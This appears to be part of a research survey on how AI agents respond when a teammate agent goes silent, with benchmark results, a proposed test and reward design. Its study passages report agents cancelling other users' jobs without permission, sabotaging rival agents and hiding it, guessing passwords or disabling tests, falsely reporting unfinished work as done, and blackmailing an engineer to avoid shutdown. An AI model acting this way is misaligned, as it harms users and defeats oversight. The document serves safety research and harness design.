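| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 97.4% | 2.80 | 45.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 51.9% | 2.64 | 45.5% |

All 13 models except Muse-Glimmer-30B lost at most 3.3 percentage points when a colleague missed a request. Those 12 did much worse when given a plausible wrong answer, which fits Kraishan's finding that agents detect error messages more readily than wrong values.

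When a colleague overlooked a request, some models recovered inefficiently. Asking again takes one extra round, and Opus 5 and Gemini used about one. GPT-5.6 Sol used nearly three and spent about half of them waiting, although the colleague needed a reminder. In 43% of tasks, it contacted that colleague more than once after the missed request.

Huang et al. also gave six models increasingly detailed hints. Even without hints, five did nearly as well as they did with reliable colleagues. The sixth recovered once a hint identified the unfinished exchange, so a harness that lists unanswered requests could help a weaker model. Keeping track became harder as more colleagues missed requests. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, fell from 96% accuracy with one such colleague to 87% and then 70% with more.

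These results show that most current models notice a missing reply and follow it up. They don't show when a model would give up, because asking again was always the right response. The agent also couldn't do the colleague's work itself, and it had no deadline that made waiting harmful.

Agents are less effective when a reminder doesn't solve the problem. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a team of four Claude agents on a job whose steps depended on one another, so one slow agent could hold up the rest. One agent sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds. In another run, an idle Gemini 3 Flash agent repeatedly offered to take over a teammate's pending tasks if someone reassigned them. It was still idle after 48 rounds. It was right not to take the tasks without permission, but its offers achieved nothing, and 45% of the replies in that run were similarly useless.

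### Agents that never ask

A peer can also seem silent because nobody has contacted it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private information and acted for a different principal. The agents included Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two GPT-5.6 models and Grok 4.6. The researchers identified 20 kinds of failure.

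Lead agents sometimes fail to contact a peer that has something they need, even when a directory lists that peer. In a legal task, a lead agent had to work on a fee letter without the related commitment letter. It reported that the commitment letter was unavailable, but it had contacted none of the three colleagues in its directory, one of whom had the letter. Whether leads asked depended mainly on the wording of the task. They usually contacted peers if the task named the documents those peers held, but often didn't if they had to notice for themselves that something was missing.

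Other leads asked but submitted their work before the reply came. This happened more often in larger teams, where more requests were open at once. In one run, the lead needed an expert report from a technical specialist, who was waiting for a financial analyst. The lead waited four times, then filed its memorandum. By the time the specialist tried to send its assessment, the lead had stopped accepting messages. The memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1, so an agent can score well even when it decides poorly about when to stop waiting.

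Some agents made the opposite error and kept querying peers that had already reported that the information was unavailable. In one group of tasks, whole teams kept asking one another questions and never submitted anything.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against the source. In one run, an agent's browsing tool refused two requests, and the agent wrongly reported that it couldn't reach the web. It never tried the command line, which would have worked, and the team failed the task. If a third agent told A that B had crashed, A might accept this just as readily, even if checking the database would show that B was still converting rows.

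The researchers used automated labelling, and people checked the most important labels. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, and they say their results show which failures occur but not how common each one is.

### Promises that agents don't keep

An agent often waits because a peer has promised something. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well agents keep such promises. Each of its 652 programming tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same software. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and check whether both features work.

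Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, succeeded in about 25% of tasks that involved building two features. A single agent that built both features succeeded roughly twice as often. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but the other worked as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were communication failures. In one of these, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, and both carried on with assumptions that might conflict.

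In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that it had. The merged program didn't contain the check. The partner couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code, so it had only the report to rely on. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange evidence a partner can verify, such as the exact text of a change. A is in a better position than these agents were because it can look at the database to see whether B has finished.

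These models are now far behind the best, so the failure rates are probably out of date. But a newer example shows that a promise to wait can also go wrong. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a team in which two agents' work collided and one told the other to wait. The second agent agreed, and its rate of submissions fell by more than half. Fifty minutes later, the first agent took the step that the second had been waiting to take. From its output alone, the second agent would have seemed to be stalling, but it was doing what its teammate had asked. Such strong leadership was rare, as one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 runs with the same model.

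### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Agents that serve different people have to coordinate without a shared goal. Paliskara and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance, using five models: Qwen3.8-max, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They compared a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The agents could message one another in some teams but not in others, which the researchers call silent teams.

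The researchers used 77 scenarios in four settings and normally ran each one 20 times per arrangement. They turned 74 of the scenarios, from every setting except the software release, into a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, with Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

| Setting | What the agents share | Coordinator | Team with messages |
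|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget of tokens, too small for everyone's jobs | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Time on the machines that test changes before a deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | A full calendar that must fit in urgent patients | 84%, 74% | 70.5%, 65% |
| Personal assistants | A group meal order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – |

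For personal assistants, the measure was how often the group's order honoured a particular request from one user. Teams without messages did far worse in the computing setting, reaching only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, silent teams did at least as well as teams with messages for most models. On the runs that both teams completed, Opus 5's silent team scored 81%, against 69.5% for its team with messages. A reliable shared record can apparently substitute for much direct messaging.

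In one scenario in the computing setting, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, so if nobody intervenes, unimportant jobs use up tokens that important ones need. Waiting is therefore a risk for the agent, unlike in the database case, where A would be safe to do nothing.

In teams of 4 Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The average number of active agents per team therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5, and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. In 96% of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent attempted any action in the last third of the night.

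Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams scored lower. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but they used different scenarios for each team size, so size may not explain all of the difference. Their analysis linked the lower scores to low participation, late starts and, most strongly, tokens used on jobs that never finished.

### Unanswered calls and unread messages

In 118 of 120 runs with silent teams of GPT-5.6-terra agents, the clinic's harness retired agents that kept giving empty replies. An empty reply may mean only that an agent has nothing to do at the moment, and patients could still call back later.

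The consequences were worst in the scenarios where a patient's information arrived over several calls. In 36 of those 60 runs, retired agents left 75 calls unanswered. At least 63 urgent patients, 6% of those in these runs, called back and reached nobody, and none got an appointment by their deadline. No other model's silent team left a call unanswered. This is the clearest harm from silence in any of these studies. Replacing a retired agent, or passing its calls to another, might have prevented it. But the experiment doesn't show how a peer would have responded if it had noticed the silence, because the agents had no way to ask one another what was wrong.

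The personal assistants' messages, by contrast, arrived but often went unread. The harness delivered a message only at the start of the recipient's next turn, so an agent could place the group's order before it saw what another user wanted. Across four models, someone had sent the request to the ordering agent in 94–99% of completed team runs, but the agent saw it before ordering in only 47–67%. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when they had seen it and 19–36% of the time when they hadn't. A's harness should therefore deliver any waiting messages before A concludes that B hasn't answered.

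Agents sometimes failed to take an action that the rules allowed, even when they had the relevant facts. The clinic's calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment, which the clinic allowed if the agent also rebooked the patient it had moved. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. These later bookings accounted for 57% of the patients not seen in time when information arrived over several calls, and 75% when it all came in one call. Even when the facts arrived separately, the agent dealing with the patient had all of them by its last action in 57% of the failures.

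### Cancelling other users' jobs

In the computing setting, any agent could cancel any job or cut its workers to zero. The written policy stated that the software didn't check who owned a job, but the policy gave agents no authority over other users' work. Paliskara and colleagues counted how often agents stopped another user's job without prior agreement or notice afterwards.

| Model | Jobs stopped without agreement or notice, per run |
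|---|---|
| GPT and Qwen models | 3.9 to 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |

The harness logged every cancellation, but Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers didn't compare its judgements with people's. The count also leaves out cases in which an agent stopped a job first and told the owner later. Those agents had no agreement either, so the true number of takeovers is higher.

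Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference itself plausibly raised the scores. In the scenario with four researchers, one of them, Rosa, has a job that needs 90 million of the 100 million tokens, while another, Nadia, needs 72 million for tests that will decide whether a product can launch. If Nadia's agent cancels Rosa's job, the tests are much more likely to finish, and the group's score rises.

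But the comparison shows only an association. A run with interference has at least one agent that was watching the budget and willing to act. That agent probably managed its own user's jobs better too, which would raise the score even if cancelling other people's jobs did no good. Comparing runs of the same scenario controls for the jobs and the budget, but not for how active the agents were. To measure the effect of interference, researchers would have to block it in a random half of the runs.

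A higher score wouldn't make the takeover acceptable, either. The score adds up the value of finished jobs and doesn't include the effect on a user who finds in the morning that someone else's agent cancelled their work. Agreement may also have been easy to get, because Rosa had told her own agent that Friday would be fine and that it could drop her job if the night was tight. Nadia's agent couldn't see that instruction, but it could have asked.

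These counts can't show whether a peer's silence makes an agent more willing to take over, because they combine owners whose agents were busy sending messages with owners whose agents had never done anything.

### Remedies, and why some failed

Paliskara and colleagues tried different remedies in each setting, using the two Claude models. In the computing setting, they added a leader with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the leader could change jobs, and in another it gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. So a team can redistribute a budget well without agents stopping one another's jobs on their own initiative. The researchers also told the leader to put tokens where they would do the most good, so its authority may not fully explain the improvement.

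The table shows remedies from the other three settings. The measures differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a setting. For the personal assistants, the researchers reran cases that had already failed, and some succeeded the second time without any change.

| Setting | Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release, hardest scenario | Ordinary team | 65% | 55% |
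| | Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| | Leader, with everyone told which changes matter most | 95% | 96% |
| Clinic | Ordinary team | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| | Stricter instructions for every agent | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| Personal assistants, earlier failures | Rerun without changes | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| | Only a leader may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| | No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

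Appointing a leader made the software team perform worse unless the leader knew the release manager's priorities. A leader who knew them could announce at the start that the least important change would miss the release, which freed the testing machine for the others. A leader made almost no difference among the personal assistants, because their problem was unread messages and a leader could also order too early.

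The clinic instructed agents to look for a routine appointment they could move before offering an urgent patient anything else, to act on information even if it came from a relative, and to book before ending the call. Teams with these instructions did better than the coordinator, but the coordinator hadn't received them. The instructions worked because they made clear that agents should use a power they already had. Similarly, if A has permission to restart B, the engineer should say when A should do so.

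The researchers wrote these remedies after seeing how the teams failed, so the improvements may be smaller in settings that nobody has studied in advance. Some of the software results also come from only five runs per scenario.

### Agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic tested what agents do when their peers are active and in the way. In each run, three agents running the same Claude model had instructions to migrate a single program, each into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They had four hours and administrator access to the machine that held the program. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

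With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They interfered with one another's programs and access, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- Force: one agent settled the matter by shutting the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue the fight.
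- Truce: all the agents agreed to a solution, such as standing down.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

A run's final outcome doesn't always show whether an agent used force earlier. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. The 98% therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5 rarely used force, and even a takeover that lasts an hour can do damage.

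Because these peers were active, the experiment is better evidence about takeovers than about silence. But it shows how badly agents can misjudge the reason for a peer's behaviour. The agents saw their work disappear and inferred hostility, when their peers just had different instructions. If A sees a migration stop and infers a crash, it may be making the same kind of mistake, because an engineer may have paused the migration.

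Similar behaviour has appeared outside experiments. Anthropic designed this test after seeing something like it in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks often kept looking for ways past a restriction where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

Many of the truces began when agents realised that their instructions conflicted. They apologised, removed their harmful programs and, as they should have done from the start, asked a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict peacefully, but only the users had the authority to choose the language.

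## Testing and training the decision

No published test covers the whole of A's decision, but several cover parts of it and show what a test for silent peers would need. A test that software can score could also serve as a training environment for agents.

### Whether to act or ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models know when they need a user's permission. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. A also needs to distinguish missing facts from missing permission, because B's records can supply a fact but not permission.

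The core of the benchmark is 48 pairs of scenarios, matched except for one feature. In one pair, a user asks for generated files to be cleaned up. The agent can either move an image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Pochampally ran each scenario five times on each of ten models. For each change, the table shows the range across models in how much it altered the share of runs in which the model acted.

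| Change within the pair | Effect on how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for this action | 78 to 100 points lower |
| The action becomes irreversible | 17 to 63 points lower |
| A mistake becomes more costly | 0 to 65 points lower |
| Other people will see the result | Between 17 points lower and 2 points higher |

The middle two rows are less reliable, because 13 of the 24 pairs behind them also changed something else.

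Pochampally also wrote a crude rule based on certain phrases and risky-sounding words. It matched the majority view of three human annotators in 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), whereas the models responded as intended in 46–71%. Agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a model's decisions depend on the features that matter.

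Models were also more cautious when they judged a proposed action than when they did the work. When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, all ten models asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. A researcher who only asked a model whether it would take over from B could easily overestimate its caution.

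When a model did ask, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted 97.5% of the time if it had simply asked for permission, but only a third of the time if it had asked about timing. A yes doesn't answer a question about timing, such as whether A should restart B now or after the next backup.

### Whether to keep trying

An agent also has to recognise when more effort won't help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding twelve kinds of fault to the environments where agents worked on 102 solvable programming repairs. Six of them, such as a read-only file system, needed outside help. Three prevented testing but still allowed useful edits, and two cleared if the agent tried again. In the last, the reported bug was already gone. Because some faults needed outside help and others were temporary, an agent could not pass every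 task by always handing over the problem or by never doing so.

Software marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know that it needed help. One refused edit wasn't enough, but a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions was. The researchers used this step to separate agents that stopped too early from those that stopped too late.

In 19,371 runs, eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. Even without the tool, an agent could end its run honestly by marking its work as unverified. The table covers the six faults that needed outside help.

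| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average further calls after seeing enough | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued until the harness stopped them | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after seeing enough | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Agents usually had enough evidence to stop after seven or eight steps, but many continued for dozens more. Some guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, always after they had enough evidence to stop. The tool came with instructions for using it, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the tool itself.

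The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and submitted no work. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%.

Chen and colleagues then had another model judge 3,149 of the agents' reports. About 74% gave a person enough information to continue. Almost all the others fell short because they didn't fully describe the agent's own progress, although they nearly always named the fault.

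The hardest difference for A is that B's silence, unlike a refused edit, doesn't leave conclusive evidence. A may never have enough evidence to know why B stopped, so it has to decide whether to escalate based on probabilities and the harm each choice could do.

### Tests that inject delays

A few researchers have added delays directly to their tests. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested software that watches a team of three agents for unsupported work, poor assignments and lack of progress. In one condition, each action an agent chose had a 30% chance of being replaced by a wait. In another, evidence that work was complete arrived two rounds late.

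The monitoring software raised the average score for completed work from 0.64 to 0.79. This average also includes runs without faults and runs with missing evidence or badly assigned work, so it doesn't measure how much the software helped with stalls. A very small neural network chose the actions in these runs. In a separate set of runs, a language model with only half a billion parameters picked from a ready-made list.

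A fixed 30% chance of not acting also makes waiting almost always the right choice. If each draw is independent, an agent fails to act four times in a row less than 1% of the time, and it still has a 70% chance of acting on the fifth. The test includes no agents that stop permanently or that a person pauses.

*MA-Mesh* (2026) describes software that replaces an agent if it doesn't respond within a set time. On web-development tasks, accuracy rose from 43.7% with a 100-second timeout to 52.7% with a 200-second one, but a 300-second timeout brought no further gain. At 100 seconds, the software probably replaced many agents that were about to finish.

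Hunt and colleagues have proposed a broader benchmark, WaitBench, with a simulated clock, a simulated person and nine families of scenarios about waiting, waking up, handing over work and dead workers. They would keep the model fixed and compare harnesses. To test an agent's judgement, researchers would instead need to compare models in the same harness.

### A proposed test for silent peers

None of these tests both hides why a peer has gone silent and lets the agent choose whether to wait, escalate or take over. The test proposed here would do both.

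Each scenario has versions in which B is dead, slow or paused by a person. In every version, A sees the same task list and length of silence, and gets no replies. The versions differ only in what happens next. Huang et al. built their versions similarly, changing how one colleague responded but not the underlying task.

Agent A can't behave differently in situations that look identical to it, so the test shouldn't require it to. The scenario should include evidence of how common each cause of the silence is, such as a log of past incidents, because otherwise there would be no agreed right answer.

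Some scenarios should also contain a clue that A can find by looking, such as a hold recorded in an operations log or a count of converted rows that is still rising. The test can then measure whether A checks before it acts.

Other pairs should vary something A can see: whether A can undo a takeover, how soon the deadline is, or whether A has permission. In these pairs, A's choice should change whenever the difference makes another option better. The tests should require A to do the work with tools, since models may be more careful when they only give an opinion.

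Researchers could report five measures:

- Premature takeovers: how often A takes over when B is slow or paused.
- Needless waits: how often A keeps waiting for a dead B when it could have taken a permitted action that would have helped.
- Useful escalations: how many of A's messages reach someone with authority, in time and with enough information, about a problem A couldn't settle alone.
- Unauthorised actions: how often A goes beyond its permission, even if B was dead and the result was good.
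- Excess cost: how much more A's choices cost than those of a decision-maker that has the same information and always picks the cheapest permitted option.

An agent that handles separate faults well may do worse when they occur together. In tests by Huang et al., GPT-5.6 Sol coped well when the only fault was a missed request, but its accuracy fell to 20% when one colleague missed a request, another left out a number and a third gave information about the wrong thing. Some scenarios should therefore combine B's silence with a faulty report from another agent.

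### Scoring the choices

Suppose that in ten logged silences like this one, B was dead in six, slow in three and paused in one. If B is slow, it reports after 10 minutes. If it is dead or paused, the engineer resolves the problem on returning after 60 minutes. A can instead message an administrator, who answers in 10 minutes and can fix a dead B but can't lift a pause. Waiting therefore delays the release by 45 minutes on average, and escalating by 15.

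Each escalation uses $30 of the administrator's time. A takeover avoids the delay but costs $40. If B was slow or paused, the takeover also does damage, which costs $50 if A can undo its changes and $2,000 if it can't. Each minute of delay costs $5 if the release is urgent and $0.40 if it isn't. A has permission for all three options and chooses once.

| Policy | Urgent, reversible | Urgent, irreversible | Not urgent, irreversible | Average | Excess cost |
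|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | $225 | $225 | $18 | $156 | $95 |
| Always take over | $60 | $840 | $840 | $580 | $519 |
| Always escalate | $105 | $105 | $36 | $82 | $21 |
| Cheapest option in each case | $60 | $105 | $18 | $61 | $0 |

B is dead in six of the ten versions, so an agent that always waits does so needlessly in those six, and one that always takes over does so prematurely in the other four. Each policy is the best choice in one case but expensive overall. Always escalating works fairly well here because the administrator's time is cheap. If many agents needed the same person and each message therefore cost $100, the excess cost of always escalating would rise from $21 to $68.

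A's decision has to be compared with the best choice available to a decision-maker that has only A's information. In the urgent, irreversible case, that choice costs $105 on average, while someone who could see B's true state would pay an average of $69. Scoring A against the $69 figure would penalize it by $36 for lacking information it had no way to get.

Averaging A's costs over all ten versions is better than scoring a single run. If B happens to be dead in that run, taking over costs $40 and escalating costs $80, so an agent that recklessly takes over would get the better score. The scorer can apply A's choice to every version because A would have made the same choice in each.

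Now suppose A has no permission to take over in the urgent, reversible case. Its cheapest permitted option is to escalate, which costs $105, but an unauthorised takeover would cost only $60. A test that scored only cost would favour breaking the rule by $45, so the test needs to count unauthorised actions separately.

In a fuller version, A could wait for a while and then switch to another option, and the reference decision-maker would follow the waiting rule worked out earlier. The penalties for damage and delay are judgements, so researchers should also report how the ranking of models changes when either is penalised more heavily.

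### What published training has achieved

Researchers have trained models to ask for help, but not in situations where another agent has stopped responding. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 software and database tasks, or made them vague. An agent usually discovers the gaps only after it starts work, and it can ask a simulated person about them. The first models tested solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.5, tested later, reached 29%.

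The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about.

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though to a lesser extent. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising what it didn't know.

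But the rewards set a low bar for asking questions. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 for coverage, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. That bar would be far too low if a busy engineer had to answer the questions. The simulated person also always answered, so the model learned nothing about waiting for a reply.

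In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) trained models to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of asking a person. The models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The general threshold is 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

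Without training, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time at this cost ratio. Telling it the costs and letting it reason first raised its accuracy to 79%. The researchers then trained it on worked examples that calculated the expected cost before giving a decision. After this training, it made the right choice in every case on a set of film preferences it had not seen in training.

In these tests, however, the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. The model had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate that probability itself. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its accuracy fell to about 84% across all cost ratios. At the four-to-one ratio, where the exact figure matters most, its accuracy fell to 48–68%.

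*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a weak model that can pass work to a stronger one. Its proofs and simulations show that the benefit of passing work on depends on how accurately the weak model judges its own chance of success. The paper leaves open whether current models judge this accurately enough. A must judge another agent's chances, which is harder, so training it to compare the downsides of its options would not be enough.

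### Designing a reward for silent peers

The proposed test could become a training environment if software ran it many times with different details. It would need a simulated clock, so that an hour of silence took no real time. Paliskara and colleagues used a clock that jumped to the next scheduled event when no agent had anything to do. The clock should also advance while A works or reasons, or A could learn that long deliberation takes no time.

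The reward for each run could be

*R* = *V* − *cD* − *W* − *λU* − *ηM*.

Here *V* is the value of the finished job, *D* is the delay in minutes and *c* is the penalty for each minute of delay. *W* is the loss from a takeover, including duplicated work and damage. *U* is the number of unauthorised actions and *λ* is the penalty for each. *M* is the number of minutes of people's attention that A uses, and *η* is the penalty for each minute.

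Leaving out any of the four cost terms would teach A a particular mistake, as the earlier figures show.

| Term left out | Case | Best choice | What training would favour instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Urgent, reversible | Take over, for $60 | Waiting, which would seem to cost nothing |
| Takeover cost and damage | Urgent, irreversible | Escalate, for $105 | Taking over, which would seem to cost nothing |
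| Unauthorised action | Urgent, reversible, no permission | Escalate, for $105 | Taking over, for $60 |
| Human attention | Not urgent, irreversible | Wait, for $18 | Escalating, which would seem to cost $6 |

Any fixed penalty *λ* can be too small if delay is expensive enough. At $50 a minute, an unauthorised but reversible takeover would save $720 compared with escalating, so with a penalty of $500, A would learn to break the rule in emergencies. OpenAI's rules don't allow this trade-off. To match them, a run with an unauthorised action should lose its entire reward and score below every run that stayed within the rules.

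The environment can also train A's estimates. It records B's true state, so it can prompt A for the probability that B is alive and subtract the squared error from the reward. A would then lose reward for false confidence even when its choice happened to turn out well.

### How training can go wrong

Many agents learn mainly from whether they complete tasks. Suppose each training run ends after 30 minutes and the agent earns a reward only if the job is done. In the worked example, waiting succeeds in three runs out of ten, escalating in nine and taking over in all ten. Training would therefore favour taking over, even where that destroys data. Chen and colleagues suspect that this kind of training led their agents to keep going after they had seen enough, though their experiment didn't test the cause. Scoring a group's total output has a similar weakness. In one setting that Paliskara and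 colleagues studied, runs in which agents stopped other users' jobs usually scored higher.

A penalty for delay can make this worse, because damage is often harder to measure than delay. For example, a corrupted address may cause no error until someone posts a letter. The environment should therefore continue the simulation long enough for a slow B to resume and conflict with A's changes, and check the data after the run ends.

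A penalty for taking over from a live peer also creates a loophole, because A could avoid the penalty by stopping B's process before taking over. The scorer should judge the takeover by B's state before A interfered and count stopping B as part of the takeover.

A penalty for escalating is not enough on its own. If A earns a reward just for sending a message, it will learn to send vague messages early. The simulated person could instead act only on what the message contains. If A doesn't say which tables B has finished, that person has to find out, which takes time and lowers A's reward.

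Agents may also learn the simulator's timing instead of how to weigh evidence. In the worked example, a slow B always reports after 10 minutes, so an agent could learn that 11 minutes of silence means B has crashed. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, one temporary fault always cleared after two failed calls, so an agent could learn to try exactly three times. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' independent stalls could learn that a silent peer is always about to act.

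Training should therefore vary the reply times and include some very long ones. It should also vary how often B is dead, slow or paused, so that A has to read the incident log. The final test should use timings and causes of silence that never appeared in training. In experiments by She and colleagues, agents adjusted their waits using earlier results shown in the prompt, without any training. An agent that can do this may cope better with a new workplace than one that has memorised a good timeout.

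### Whether reasons carry over to new situations

Training can also use written demonstrations of an agent behaving well. A demonstration might show only that A messages the engineer and leaves the live tables alone. A fuller one would also give A's reasons, such as the chance that someone paused B, and explain why A would have gone ahead on a test copy.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that such reasons help, though it studies a different problem. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's models sometimes did serious wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three such tests.

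| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of declining in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples whose answers also reasoned about ethics | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to agents that stop responding. In those conversations the person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but training on them improved how the model behaved when it had to act. This training matched the results of the largest set of look-alike examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

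Training on examples that resembled the tests had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the ones in the table.

By analogy, developers could train a model on conversations in which someone asks whether to finish an absent colleague's report, or whether to cancel an order that a supplier hasn't confirmed. Good answers would explain why silence isn't consent and why it matters whether the step can be undone. The developers could then test the model on database migrations, which the training conversations didn't include.

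The analogy is imperfect because blackmail is plainly wrong, whereas A often has to choose between acceptable options with different drawbacks. A could learn from reasons that it needs permission and that someone may have paused B, but it needs records and practice to learn whether to wait 20 minutes or 40. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. If the environment rewards hasty takeovers, good explanations may not undo the effect.

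### What to leave to the harness

Training can make an agent less likely to take over wrongly, but it can't rule that out. If training cut the chance to 1% per agent per silence, at least one of 20 agents deciding independently would still take over wrongly in 18% of such silences. A harness that blocks changes to live tables can prevent all of these mistakes if every route to the tables passes through it. A block is therefore better protection than training against irreversible actions that an agent doesn't have permission to take.

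A harness can also help an agent decide. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that watched for patterns of failure and reminded the model to review what it could still do. They tested it on Qwen3-Coder-30B without retraining the model, which had rarely used the tool for handing over problems. When the fault needed outside help, the model handed it over in 43% of runs, up from 16%. Simulated help then removed the fault, and the share of successful repairs rose from 8% to 22%. Results on tasks without faults barely changed.

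Clear written rules can also be very effective. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy on when to ask, they followed it 97–100% of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. So the engineer's few sentences about what to do if B goes silent may help more than a long training programme, if the engineer foresaw the situation.

The harness can't handle every case, because a monitor detects only the patterns its designers thought of, and a timeout that suits small tables will be wrong for large ones. Software also can't easily determine whether a test copy would serve the engineer's purpose, or what the engineer needs to know. Training is more useful for these choices, particularly when A can undo its mistakes.

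Blocking an action can also provoke the behaviour the block is meant to prevent if nothing else is done. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents guessed passwords after a refusal, but did so much less often when they had a tool for handing over the problem. A harness that refuses a change to the live tables should therefore tell A how to ask for permission.

Developers should train A with the same blocks in place, but a block can hide what A has learned. If the harness stops every forbidden change and the reward ignores the attempt, A has no reason to stop trying, and it may succeed in a workplace with weaker controls. Chen and colleagues counted unsafe requests even when the system refused them, and developers should likewise penalize blocked attempts during training.
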